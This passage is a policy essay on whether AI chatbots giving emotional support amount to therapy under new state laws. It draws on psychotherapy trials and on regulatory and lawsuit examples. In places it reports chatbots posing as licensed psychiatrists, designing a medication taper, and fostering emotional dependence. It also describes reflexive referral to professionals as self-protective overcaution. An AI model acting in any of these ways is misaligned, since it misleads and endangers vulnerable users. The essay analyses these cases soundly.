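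On the third route, the treatment gets the patient to do something healthy, such as thinking less harshly about themselves or getting on better with other people. Wampold's list also includes expressing difficult emotions, which gives the defender an argument, because a person who types out her fear to a chatbot at night is already doing that. A warm chatbot can therefore provide a little of the third route just by listening. It provides much more if it suggests that she ring her sister or ride one stop.

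Wampold himself has warned against reducing the model to warmth. *Expanding the Lens of Evidence-Based Practice in Psychotherapy* (Laska, Gurman and Wampold, 2014) lists five common misunderstandings of the common factors approach. The first two are that a relationship with a therapist is enough by itself and that supportive counselling is the same as the common factors. Researchers often use supportive counselling as a comparison treatment, and some versions forbid what most therapists would naturally do. In one trial for people traumatised by car accidents, the supportive therapists gave little advice and took care not to encourage driving. A client who asked about a particular journey was told to listen to their body.

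A no-therapy rule, read as a rule about method, would put a chatbot in much the same position as those therapists. So the second premise is best supported for a chatbot that explains and suggests as well as consoles, which is the kind a method rule would restrict. For a chatbot that only consoles, the premise depends mostly on the first route, where the question of genuineness is hardest to avoid.

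### What warmth achieves without training or technique

The best-known test of the first premise is a trial that Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley published in 1979, which *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (Fiorentino Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. To separate common factors from specific techniques, Strupp and Hadley had one group of college students with general interpersonal difficulties see highly experienced therapists, and a comparable group see college professors who had no training in therapy but were known for "warmth, trustworthiness, and interest in students". The students met with them twice a week for three to four months, and the professors could talk in whatever way they thought most helpful.

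The therapists' clients and the professors' clients both improved more than two control groups did, and their improvement did not differ significantly. Strupp and Hadley concluded that the benefit came from factors present in any benign human relationship.

But the trial had only about fifteen students in each of its two groups, which gave it roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a medium difference (d = 0.5), one large enough to matter. Strupp and Hadley also never measured how warm the therapists and professors were. They assumed both were equally warm, and Strupp later regretted not making sure of this beforehand. Even a truly equal result would not show that the therapists and professors helped students in the same way. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (2020) points out that two treatments can work equally well by different means.

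Besides warmth, the professors gave each student regular appointments and the attention of a respected adult, within a project that was supposed to help. *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* (Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2015) suggests that the professors may have done well because all the other common factors were present in both groups. If so, the study supports the first premise as it stands but provides little evidence about the effect of warmth on its own.

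Two later studies support the same conclusion. Burlingame and Barlow repeated the comparison in group therapy, using professors whom students already sought out for personal advice, and again found no significant difference. Anderson and colleagues changed the design to vary interpersonal skill. As helpers, they chose 23 doctoral students who had scored either high or low on a social skills questionnaire and in their responses to simulated therapy situations. Eleven were training in clinical psychology, and 12 came from other fields, such as biology and history. Forty-five undergraduates with a diagnosable disorder then had seven sessions with one of the helpers, while another 20 had no treatment.

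Clients of the highly skilled helpers improved more and reported a better alliance, while clinical training made a negligible difference to either. Even the less skilled helpers' clients did better than the untreated group. But none of the clients had been looking for help, and the clinical students were only partway through their training, so the trial was not a fair test of what a full professional education adds. The eight abilities that counted as skill include empathy, warmth, verbal fluency, persuasiveness and the capacity to raise hope. Language models are at least fluent, and none of the eight obviously requires a professional qualification.

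Larger numbers come from trials of non-directive supportive therapy, in which a therapist listens and offers support without steering the client or teaching techniques. Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues (2012) pooled 31 studies in *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression*. Supportive therapy beat control conditions by g = 0.58 (g is d with a small correction for sample size), and other therapies beat supportive therapy by 0.20. They estimated that non-specific factors account for 49.6 per cent of the improvement and specific techniques for 17.1 per cent. The remaining third would have happened anyway, since people on waiting lists and in usual care also improve.

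Unlike the pie chart from 1992, these percentages come from trial data, but they are less precise than they look. They are the two effect sizes turned into shares (0.58 is to 0.20 as 49.6 is to 17.1), which makes sense only if the effects of therapy's ingredients simply add together. If techniques work only when the relationship is good, as Wampold believes, the total effect can't be divided this way.

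A newer analysis, *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024), covers 48 trials with 5,075 participants and has similar findings. Supportive therapy did better than control conditions by 0.53 and worse than other therapies by 0.21. In the 14 comparisons where researchers included supportive therapy as more than a control, the gap with other therapies shrank to 0.05 and was no longer significant. Some of the apparent value of techniques may therefore come from trials that used a weak version of supportive therapy.

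This is good evidence that much of the benefit of therapy for depression doesn't depend on a particular technique. It is weaker evidence about warmth, because clients in supportive therapy have still gone to a professional's office for treatment and expect it to work. Some of Wampold's second route is therefore present even if the therapist explains nothing.

Telephone calls from strangers come closer to what a warm chatbot offers. In *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 240 clients of a Texas meal delivery charity, averaging about 69 years old, to four weeks of calls or no calls. The 16 callers, aged 17 to 23, had an hour of training in listening and asking about whatever the other person brought up, and learned no therapeutic techniques. The calls were meant to last less than ten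 minutes, though some ran longer.

Average depression scores fell from 6.3 to 4.8 among those who received calls and barely changed among those who didn't. The difference between the groups at the end was d = 0.31 for depression and 0.35 for anxiety. Loneliness improved clearly on one scale but not significantly on a second. These effects are modest, the researchers had not selected participants for depression or anxiety, and the study took place during the first summer of the pandemic. Participants also knew whether they were getting calls, which may have influenced their answers. Still, the people who received calls felt better on average, even though nobody diagnosed them, explained their distress or gave them exercises.

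All of these helpers were human. A lonely man of 70 may feel better partly because a 19-year-old chose to spend time with him, and no chatbot can give him that. So the trials support the first premise fairly well, but testing the second requires evidence about chatbots.

### What people who confide in chatbots say helps

Trials of chatbots can show whether users improve, but the second premise also needs evidence that what users value resembles the common factors, and interviews and diaries can show whether it does. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) recruited adults who already turned to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks, participants filled in a diary form after such conversations, and then gave an interview. The 24 who finished produced 92 diary entries and shared 75 transcripts.

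All 24 mentioned convenience. One called the chatbot the "quickest option", and another wrote that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". Most also described it as a source of useful information, personalised advice and positive emotions, and said they had fewer social and privacy worries than when they relied on people. Their trust grew as the chatbot came to seem familiar with their circumstances, and feeling in control of the conversation also helped.

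Much of this fits Wampold's routes. He thinks therapy is an unusual relationship partly because clients can say anything without social consequences. Participants believed their chats were private, which the companies may not ensure, and that belief seems to have been enough to make them talk. Advice tailored to a person's situation can supply both an explanation and something to do. Convenience, however, is not on Frank's or Wampold's list of common factors. A therapist's client has to wait for the next appointment, so if part of the relief comes from getting an answer within seconds, that part doesn't help to show that the chatbot works as therapy does.

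Volpato and colleagues also summarise earlier interview studies, some of which included users of companion chatbots such as Replika. Users said the chatbots made them happier and were much better than older mental health apps, but complained that they failed to convey authentic empathy and could not lead a therapeutic process. The first complaint is Rogers's worry about genuineness, and it comes from users, whose perception was supposed to settle the matter. A study of support for social anxiety suggests that this perception varies from person to person. People with more severe anxiety came to trust the AI because they found it empathetic and non-judgemental, while inaccuracy and poor memory put off those with milder symptoms.

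In the transcripts that Volpato and colleagues collected, the chatbots wrote in a uniformly positive, personalised and persuasive style. The researchers think this style builds trust and makes it harder for people to keep in mind that they are talking to a machine. This lends some support to the idea that software can lead people to perceive a caring listener even when they know it is a machine.

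None of these accounts can show that anyone's mental health improved. The diary study recruited frequent users, most of them young, and excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health. It therefore left out people who had tried a chatbot once, found it hollow and stopped using it.

### From a shared benefit to an empty rule

If both premises are true, at least for loneliness and mild depression, then whether a no-therapy rule forbids only the name "therapy" depends on the kind of rule.

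The conclusion is most plausible for a role rule. Under AB 489, two chatbots could send a grieving user the same 999 messages, and only one would break the law, because its last message implied that it was a licensed psychologist. If the 999 messages provided the help, the law distinguishes between two conversations with nearly the same effect. But the contextual model, which is the argument's best support, suggests that the one message matters. Expectations are one of the three routes by which therapy works in this model, and patients form them partly from signs of authority such as diplomas. On that theory, a rule that stops a chatbot from falsely claiming a professional title also removes part of what makes the treatment work.

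A method rule always forbids more than a name, since it stops the chatbot from setting the woman a programme of train rides. The defender can call the rule empty only by claiming that such methods add very little. That claim is plausible for depression, where the advantage of other therapies over supportive listening is an effect size of 0.2 at most and may be close to zero. It is much harder to believe for a fear of trains. Wampold puts the differences between treatments at about d = 0.20 at most for specific disorders too, though other researchers maintain that some treatments are clearly better for some disorders. But comparisons between established treatments mostly set one procedure against another, so they don't show how she would do with a listener who had no procedure.

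If the argument succeeds, a legislature could drop the rule as pointless or extend it to warmth, as Illinois has done for licensed professionals. Extending it that way for general-purpose chatbots would require them to answer a bereaved person coldly, which few people would want. Anyone who wants to keep both the warmth and the rule has to reject step 4, most simply by denying that an ingredient of therapy amounts to therapy.

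## The view that therapy is a role and a method, which a rule can exclude

A widow whose hairdresser listens to her every six weeks may feel less lonely, sleep better, and tell her daughter it was as good as therapy. Nobody infers that the hairdresser practises psychotherapy or needs a licence to keep listening. Friends and priests comfort people too, and the Illinois act explicitly exempts religious counselling and peer support.

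A defender of no-therapy rules can therefore accept that a warm chatbot helps, even for some of the same reasons as a therapist, and still deny that it gives therapy. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) reports an expert view that ChatGPT may be therapeutic but lacks scientific validation as a tool for psychotherapy. This view relies on the same distinction, since "therapeutic" describes an effect, which a dog can also have, while "psychotherapy" names an activity.

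### What therapy adds to comfort

*Waiting for a digital therapist* (Grodniewicz and Hohol, 2023) starts from the American Psychological Association's description of psychotherapy as communication between patients and therapists that is meant to relieve distress, solve problems in people's lives, and change ways of thinking and acting that hold them back. The association says therapy differs from talking to a friend because the therapist has specialised training, the relationship exists only for the client's benefit, and the two agree on when they will meet and for how long.

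This contrast distinguishes therapists from friends better than it distinguishes them from chatbots. A user doesn't have to comfort a chatbot in return, and can open the app at nine every evening. Therapists differ more clearly from chatbots in the responsibilities they take on.

Suppose the woman who avoids the underground finds a therapist. They agree that the problem is her fear of another panic attack and that her goal is to commute by train by the summer, and they plan longer and longer rides. The therapist asks early on whether she has thought about suicide, because the answer could change the plan. If the treatment is negligent, she can complain to a licensing board or sue. The therapist must keep what she says confidential, with narrow exceptions, and they both know roughly when the sessions will end. A friend who rides one stop with her on a Saturday may help just as much that day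 but has taken on none of these commitments.

Bordin's definition of the working alliance as a bond, agreed goals and agreed tasks supports the same distinction. A user who says that a chatbot understands her has described a bond. If they have not agreed on what she wants to change or what each of them will do about it, the goals and tasks are missing. But working alliances also occur outside therapy, as between student and teacher, so agreed goals and tasks aren't enough to make something therapy. The goal also has to concern a mental health problem, and one party has to have undertaken to treat it.

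Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois regulator, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Newsday that therapy is "more than just word exchanges". He said it requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, and that AI can't truly replicate any of them. Responsibility is the safest of the three to rely on, because software is getting good at sounding as if it has empathy and clinical judgement. In *Warning* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances wrote that all the recent chatbot therapy sessions he had reviewed were good, that some were brilliant, and that he would have taken the chatbots for experienced clinicians. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared chatbots' answers with therapists' and concluded that the chatbots' answers rivalled the therapists' in perceived quality but lacked accountability and oversight.

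Writing better replies does not make a model accountable. Accountability matters because people act on what chatbots tell them. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* cites a large randomised trial in which up to 79 per cent of participants followed a language model's advice after one 20-minute session, even on decisions hard to reverse.

The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy points out that state boards license only people, but a legislature could create a licence for software and hold its maker accountable. That would weaken the case for excluding chatbots from therapy, though therapy and comfort would still be distinct.

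### How the law on unlicensed practice draws the line

States have long enforced a similar distinction against people. In the Hastings Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen explain that Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, like similar laws elsewhere, covers both presenting oneself as a doctor and doing what doctors do. These correspond closely to the role and method readings.

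Neither the role nor the method depends on whether the patient gets better. Pennsylvania's suit over Emilie, the Character.AI psychiatrist, doesn't allege that the chatbot injured anyone or that its answers were clinically wrong. An unlicensed surgeon whose patients all recover has still broken the law, and few people would call the law incoherent for that reason. Licensing laws restrict who may take on certain work even though unlicensed people may be able to help, partly because patients often can't judge the quality of the work until it is too late.

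California's existing law has the same two parts for talking treatments. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), it prohibits unlicensed people from practising marriage and family therapy, clinical social work or professional clinical counselling and, separately, from using the titles. The board can fine someone up to $5,000 for unlicensed practice. Nevada's AI law also has both parts. According to a January 2026 summary by the same board, companies may not program an AI system to present itself as a therapist or to provide services within a mental health professional's scope of practice. Because of the second prohibition, the law restricts methods more than its limits on marketing suggest.

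Amir and colleagues doubt that a conduct rule will work well for chatbots, because someone must decide when a conversation becomes professional practice. A surgeon's incision is easy to identify, but therapists work mainly through conversation, and the same exchange can be support, diagnosis and treatment at once. Human therapy at least has outward signs, such as an appointment, a fee or a clinic. A chatbot is always available, usually for a flat subscription, and people use the same window for help with homework and when they are in despair.

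This shows that the boundary is blurred, but there can still be clear cases on either side. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication. Whatever a court decides, their focus on the schedule is understandable, because it is a plan for one patient's illness, with steps and dates. The nearest equivalent in talking therapy is a programme of train rides for one woman's phobia, whereas telling her that panic is frightening involves no such plan.

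### Whether software can be a therapist at all

Some philosophers would say that a chatbot can't give therapy because it can't be a therapist. Sedlakova and Trachsel (2022), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, argue that conversational AI, unlike a human therapist, is not an equal partner in a conversation and should be restricted to specific functions. As Grodniewicz and Hohol summarise the argument, a chatbot is not a therapist because it is not an agent, but it is more than a tool because people may experience it as an agent. The argument is that a chatbot can't help a patient gain insight, which is central to therapy, because it can't give and ask for reasons or understand the concepts it uses.

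In their published reply, *Therapeutic conversational artificial intelligence and the acquisition of self-understanding*, Grodniewicz and Hohol (2023) agree that current systems are not digital therapists but think the point about insight is more complicated. Elsewhere they suggest that a chatbot using cognitive behavioural techniques could make someone better able to notice how their thoughts, feelings and behaviour are connected, which is at least part of understanding oneself. A paper diary can also do this without understanding anything.

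Hartford and Stein (2024), in *The Machine Speaks*, summarise a more direct objection that they find compelling. If what matters is that the patient feels supported and reflects on themselves, then requiring a second mind in the conversation assumes from the start that AI can't qualify. Human therapists have minds and still regularly fail to produce any insight.

The objection is a good one, but it doesn't weaken the case for a rule. A no-therapy rule may even be easier to defend if chatbots *could* be therapists, since it would then forbid something possible. If Sedlakova and Trachsel are right, a ban on AI therapy seems to prohibit something that can't happen. Aiming the rule at simulated therapy solves this problem. Similarly, an unlicensed person can't be a licensed psychologist, but the law still stops them from acting as one. Sedlakova has since moved closer to this view. In DIZH's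 *DSI Insights* (2025), a column published by a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, she proposes understanding conversational AI as a fictional character and being open that its care is simulated.

The dispute dates back to the first chatbots. In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues reported a program that could conduct "psychotherapeutic dialogue", and imagined computers treating several hundred patients an hour. The same year, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a Rogerian therapist. Ranisch and Meier (2026), in *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy*, recount how the two men fell out. Colby thought the only important question was whether such a program could benefit patients. Weizenbaum thought it would be wrong to use one even if it did, because a computer should not replace a person in work that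 involves "interpersonal respect, understanding and love".

Weizenbaum's objection to chatbots giving therapy applies at least as strongly to friendship as to filling in a thought diary. If he is right, a chatbot should not console people at all. Defenders of the current rules, who want chatbots to be kind but not to give therapy, need a narrower argument based on the responsibility therapists accept and the methods they use.

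### A treatment without a title

A trial in Zimbabwe, which had ten psychiatrists for 13 million people at the time, provides evidence that the method can matter without the professional title. In *Effect of a primary care-based psychological intervention on symptoms*, Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016) tested a treatment called the Friendship Bench. They randomly assigned 24 clinics in Harare to offer either the treatment or an improved version of usual care. They randomised clinics instead of patients because the treatment required training each clinic's staff. They enrolled 573 adults who scored at least 9 out of 14 on a local questionnaire about symptoms of common mental disorders, and excluded anyone with suicidal intent or current psychosis. Most participants were women, and about two in five were HIV positive.

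Lay health workers delivered the treatment. They were all women, with an average age of 53 and ten years of schooling. After nine days of training, they followed a detailed script for six sessions of problem-solving therapy on a bench outside the clinic. The patient listed her problems, which might include unemployment or violence at home, chose one to work on, found a feasible solution and agreed on a plan. She received text messages and calls encouraging her to carry it out. If she missed a session, the health worker rang or visited.

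After the third session the worker measured the patient's symptoms again, and a psychiatrist assessed anyone who had become worse or had suicidal thoughts. Senior health promotion officers supervised the workers, and the researchers used recordings to check that the workers had covered the essential parts of the script. Patients could also join a weekly group in which they talked about their experiences while crocheting bags to sell.

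Patients at the comparison clinics received a nurse's evaluation, brief supportive counselling, information about mental disorders, medication if they needed it, and two or three supportive messages or calls. Both groups started with an average symptom score of about 10.5. Six months later, the average was 3.8 among Friendship Bench patients and 8.9 among comparison patients. On a separate questionnaire, 13.7 per cent of Friendship Bench patients had symptoms of depression, compared with 49.9 per cent of comparison patients.

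The health workers had no professional qualification in mental health, so a qualification can't have produced the difference. They had a script, an agreed problem, a plan, a check for danger, a supervisor and a fixed number of sessions. This is nearly everything therapy adds to comfort, apart from the licence. The Friendship Bench is plainly a psychological treatment, but a rule that protected only the title "therapist" would not affect it. This is a good reason to define therapy partly by its method.

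The trial is weaker evidence that method matters more than warmth. The health workers spent far more time with their patients than the comparison group's staff did, with a median of five sessions that usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Chibanda and colleagues could not separate the effect of the problem-solving from that of the crochet group. They also think patients' trust in these mature local women probably helped form a strong alliance. To isolate the effect of the script, they would have needed a third set of clinics where equally warm women visited just as often and talked about whatever came up. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* also includes a later trial of the Friendship Bench among Zimbabweans with HIV, and lists no outcome that had improved by 12 months, so the large difference in 2016 may not carry over to every group.

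The Friendship Bench also shows that a rule against a method might exclude something that helps, even if the rule is coherent. If someone can learn a useful treatment in nine days and deliver it from a script, software can probably deliver some version of it too. A lay worker who offered the same six sessions to the public in Chicago would plausibly violate the Illinois ban on unlicensed therapy unless she qualified as a peer supporter.

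### Four replies to one message

A man writes to a general-purpose chatbot at night. He lost his job last week, he can't sleep and he feels worthless. The chatbot might send any of these replies:

- Practical information: "File for unemployment benefits this week, because a late claim can cost you money. For sleep, try getting up at the same time every day, even after a bad night."
- A sympathetic sentence: "I'm so sorry. Losing a job hurts, and everything feels worse at three in the morning."
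- Reflective listening with an open question: "It sounds as if you lost more than a salary, and the nights leave you alone with that. What goes through your mind when you can't sleep?"
- A thought record with a follow-up: "Let's test the thought 'I'm worthless'. Write down what happened just before it, how strongly you believe it from 0 to 100, the evidence for and against it, and a fairer version. Tomorrow at nine I'll ask how it went."

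| Reply | Role reading | Method reading | Effect reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical information | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on whether and how it helps |
| Sympathetic sentence | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on whether and how it helps |
| Reflective listening | Allowed | Disputed | Depends on whether and how it helps |
| Thought record | Allowed, unless the follow-up implies a professional | Forbidden | Depends on whether and how it helps |

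The role reading allows all four, because the AI doesn't claim to be a therapist in any of them. A promise to check in tomorrow probably wouldn't break a law like California's AB 489, even if someone argued that it implies a professional relationship, because the law concerns implied licences.

On the method reading, the thought record is a clear violation. It involves selecting a thought to change, applying a technique called cognitive restructuring, setting homework and arranging a follow-up. The therapy chatbot Woebot did much the same in an exchange that Grodniewicz and Hohol reproduce. When a user entered "Nobody loves me", Woebot asked whether the thought assumed that one bad event meant things would stay bad, told the user that this was called overgeneralisation, and later invited the user to write a more balanced version. It would be arbitrary to forbid Woebot to do this and let a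 general-purpose chatbot do it.

The practical reply also includes advice used in therapy, since getting up at a fixed time is part of the standard behavioural treatment for insomnia. But the same advice appears in leaflets, and the chatbot has not agreed to treat him just because it passes that advice on.

Reflective listening is the difficult case. Client-centred therapists do little else, and under the Illinois act licensed professionals may not delegate reflecting a client's emotions to AI. But a good friend might send the same two sentences. The defender's best answer is that reflections become a method only when someone uses them repeatedly towards an agreed aim, such as changing how the man sees himself. This answer is reasonable, but it means that anyone applying a method rule has to judge whole conversations, while a chatbot writes one reply at a time. A company can't apply the rule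 just by giving its chatbot a list of forbidden phrases.

The effect reading gives the strangest results, because nobody can know whether a reply breaks the rule until the man has reacted to it. The chatbot complies if he finds the thought record pointless and ignores it, but breaks the rule if the sympathetic sentence calms him as a therapist's would have and he sleeps. A company could comply most reliably by making its chatbot useless to distressed people. Anyone who finds this absurd already accepts that therapy is something other than its effects.

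None of the four replies asks the most important question, whether the man is thinking about suicide, although he is sleepless and newly unemployed and feels worthless. A sensible method rule would let a chatbot ask this even if risk assessment belongs to therapy. Anyone may ask whether a person wants to die and give them the number of a crisis line. A clinician also judges how great the danger is and what treatment it calls for, and is accountable for that judgement. A legislature that wants a method rule should include an explicit exception for asking about suicide, because a cautious company might otherwise train its chatbot to avoid the subject.

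### Leaving the category with a disclaimer

Critics say companies can escape any such rule with a sentence in their terms and conditions. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told MedCity News' *Faceless Advice, Real Consequences* that no company legally claims its chatbot delivers therapy. Companies describe almost all of them as wellness tools or emotional support. He thinks enforcement is impossible, because the laws prohibit something that companies already say their chatbots don't do.

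The chatbot Earkick shows how easily a label can change. According to the Associated Press, its makers at first avoided calling it a therapist, but they adopted the word after users began using it in reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025, the company replaced "Your empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care" on its website. It did not restrict access in Illinois, where its chief executive found the new law "very muddy".

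Torous's objection works against a rule that excludes only the role of therapist, though even that rule achieves something if it stops companies from advertising therapists that don't exist. The objection is much weaker against a rule that excludes therapeutic methods. A man who puts up a sign saying "not a dentist" and then drills teeth is practising dentistry. If Earkick's chatbot took a user through a course of treatment for depression, the company's use of the words "self care" on its website should not determine whether the chatbot was providing therapy. Amir and colleagues leave open whether a disclaimer can outweigh conduct that contradicts it. They expect to learn little from the Emilie case about the many conversations in which a chatbot claims no licence but provides something very much like care.

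A company also weakens its disclaimer when it compares its product with human therapy, because it then has little reason to object if a regulator makes the same comparison. Grodniewicz and Hohol found that Woebot's website presented it as a "mental health ally" but also advertised that it had no appointments or waiting rooms. The makers of another chatbot, Tess, advertised it as 98 per cent cheaper than face-to-face therapy.

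A more serious problem is that a general-purpose chatbot can disclaim therapy and keep operating, but a product designed for treatment has little left to offer if it does the same. The therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois and told them that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm". R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* similarly argues that in Illinois an unlicensed life coach may guide a client through a session with a chatbot, but a licensed psychologist may not, even to test whether the chatbot is safe.

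The complaint about life coaches is partly overstated. The act's exemptions don't mention them, so a coach whose sessions amounted to treatment could still break the general ban. But R Street is right about psychologists, and a legislature could let them supervise a chatbot without giving up the distinction between therapy and comfort.

### When the user supplies the role

Sometimes users, rather than companies, make a chatbot into a therapist. For some of the false doctors that White describes, a reporter had to write the description first. MedCity News reports that Sophie Rottenberg, 29, named her ChatGPT therapist Harry. She told it several times that she wanted to kill herself. Harry urged her to reach out to someone, but it had no means of alerting anyone itself, and she died by suicide. Her mother, Laura Reiley, later found the conversations.

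Torous is right that regulators can't control what people choose to discuss with a freely available tool, but they can regulate how the tool responds when someone asks it to act as a therapist. A company can train a chatbot to listen to Rottenberg without accepting the role of Harry, and to remind her that no one is monitoring her safety. Nevada's wording may not require this, since it covers how a company programs its system, and a user's instruction is arguably not programming by the company. A rule about roles would also be a weak protection, because a chatbot could comply by declining the title and then talk to her in exactly the same way.

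Therapy can also develop without anyone asking for it. The man who lost his job gets sympathy on the first night. By the fifth night he and the chatbot have agreed to work on his habit of calling himself worthless, and by the tenth it asks whether he did what they discussed. They now have a goal and tasks, though neither proposed treatment and no single message marks the start. The same can happen with a sympathetic neighbour who gradually starts seeing him every Tuesday about his depression. The neighbour will probably get tired or suggest a professional, but a chatbot won't get tired, so its maker has to decide when it should suggest one.

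Such a course of treatment depends on memory. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) explains that a language model by itself retains nothing from earlier conversations and has no commitment to them. A chatbot can keep a promise like "Tomorrow at nine I'll ask how it went" only if the company stores what the man said and lets the chatbot contact him first.

Memory therefore makes it easier for a chatbot to drift into therapy, but it also gives regulators something more definite to examine than the wording of individual replies. They can check whether a company has designed its product to record treatment goals, track a user's mood scores or send reminders about homework. These features resemble the appointments and case notes that help identify a human therapist's work. They also overlap with what people want from any good assistant, so a rule would have to be specific. It could allow a chatbot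 to remember that a user's mother has died but forbid it to schedule a weekly session to treat the user's grief.

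## The view that rules should govern conduct and effects, not the label

Suppose the chatbot never gives the man who lost his job a thought record. It listens kindly to him for three hours every night, and by spring he has stopped ringing his brother. A no-therapy rule that bans only posing as a therapist or using a therapist's methods would not have protected him, because the chatbot did neither. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death raises the same problem in a far more serious case, since no interpretation of such a rule covers what the suit alleges.

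A third view is that lawmakers and companies should worry less about whether a conversation is therapy and more about what it does to the user. This view aims to prevent harm, above all emotional dependence, whereas the effect reading would forbid chatbots from helping people the way therapy does. Emotional dependence here means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that crowds out other relationships or that the user can't easily stop.

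The American Psychological Association comes close to this view in its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). It urges lawmakers to set standards for each kind of tool people use for their mental health, "regardless of intent". It also wants a law against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, so it treats a rule about the chatbot's role as part of the answer.

People who care most about effects still disagree about warmth. Some want chatbots to be colder, while others want them to stay kind and discourage people from depending on them.

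### Taking the warmth out

Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, want rules that make chatbots harder to bond with. Chatbots would end conversations after a set period, limit daily interactions, erase past chats and avoid simulating empathy or care. They would also block or redirect risky topics such as self-harm, and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a therapist, a person or a friend.

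Dignum and colleagues argue that empathy and constant availability are design choices that lead people to confide in software that doesn't understand them. Trust then spreads from one use to another, so someone who started by using a chatbot for work emails may end up asking it about their marriage. They think it is unfair and ineffective to tell users to resist a product designed to win their trust. They also expect companies to keep the human-like style unless regulators intervene, because it has made chatbots so popular.

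This proposal rules out two of the four replies that the man might have received on his first night, the sympathetic sentence and the reflection, because both simulate care. It allows the practical advice and most of the thought record, which is a procedure and needs no warmth, although a chatbot without memory couldn't ask the next evening how it went. A rule against warmth therefore forbids nearly the opposite of what a rule against therapeutic methods forbids.

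It would also affect many people. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the figure was almost half.

Making the chatbot colder would not give any of them someone else to talk to. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, a study by Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), said she wished she could talk her feelings through with a person instead of a bot, but she didn't have one. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that these tools may be the only private outlet for some young people, such as those whose homes are unsafe. It still recommends milder versions of several of the same measures, including reminders to take breaks, limits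 on memory and fewer human-like features.

Making chatbots cooler would also hurt people who are already attached to them. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes research in which some users grieved when a companion's personality changed. A participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study, who had built a romantic persona in ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had "lobotomized" the persona when it withdrew the underlying model. This is a reason to make changes gradually and warn people in advance, but a weaker reason to leave chatbots as they are, since people who start with a cooler chatbot have no such relationship to lose.

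Dignum and colleagues concede that their measures are only partial solutions, because frustrated users may find workarounds or switch to providers without safeguards. The users who most want warmth are probably the most likely to switch. There is a stronger case for time limits, and some heavy users say they would like conversations to have a natural end. But a fixed limit could also cut off the man just after he has mentioned suicide, so it would need an exception and someone to decide when it applies.

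### Keeping the warmth and limiting the reliance

Anthropic has chosen the other approach for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid fostering reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve.

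Under the same passage, Claude can give emotional support to a person who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friendship adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

The reflection test respects the user's own judgement, which a daily cap does not, but it is hard to apply to someone with few alternatives. The woman who wished she had a person to talk to might endorse her reliance on a chatbot, given that she has nobody else, and still reject it as a way to live. Claude will keep talking to her every night if it goes by the first answer, and will keep encouraging her to find people, which she may already have tried, if it goes by the second. Claude also has to guess what she would endorse from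 what she types, and a person who is hiding how much she uses it won't mention how much she does.

Askell and colleagues also explain why they avoid a simple rule about referrals. They think narrow training often has broad effects on how a model understands itself. If Claude were trained to "always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even in the unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person, it might generalise from the rule and see itself as an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person" it is talking to. That trait could then affect conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

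Suppose a widow who already sees a grief counsellor wants to talk about her husband's garden. A chatbot that ends every reply by suggesting she see a professional protects its maker, but it tells her nothing new and may make her feel that she has said something alarming. Askell and colleagues describe the effect on Claude's character as a risk, which is weaker evidence than an experimental result. But the drawbacks for the widow are reason enough to reject the rule, even if the training effect turns out to be small.

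This view is compatible with Anthropic's protocol on suicide, under which Claude refers people at risk to professionals. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, but accept that rules make sense where mistakes have severe consequences. They also allow a business that builds a product on Claude to tell it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics at all, so warmth is a default that the business can switch off for its own customers.

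### How OpenAI defines and scores emotional reliance

Judgement is difficult to check from outside. OpenAI has tried to turn the same concern into something it can count. Its taxonomy, a detailed guide to good and bad responses, separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns of use. The main example of a worrying pattern is a user who seems to have formed an "exclusive attachment" to ChatGPT that harms their relationships with other people, their well-being or their ability to meet their obligations.

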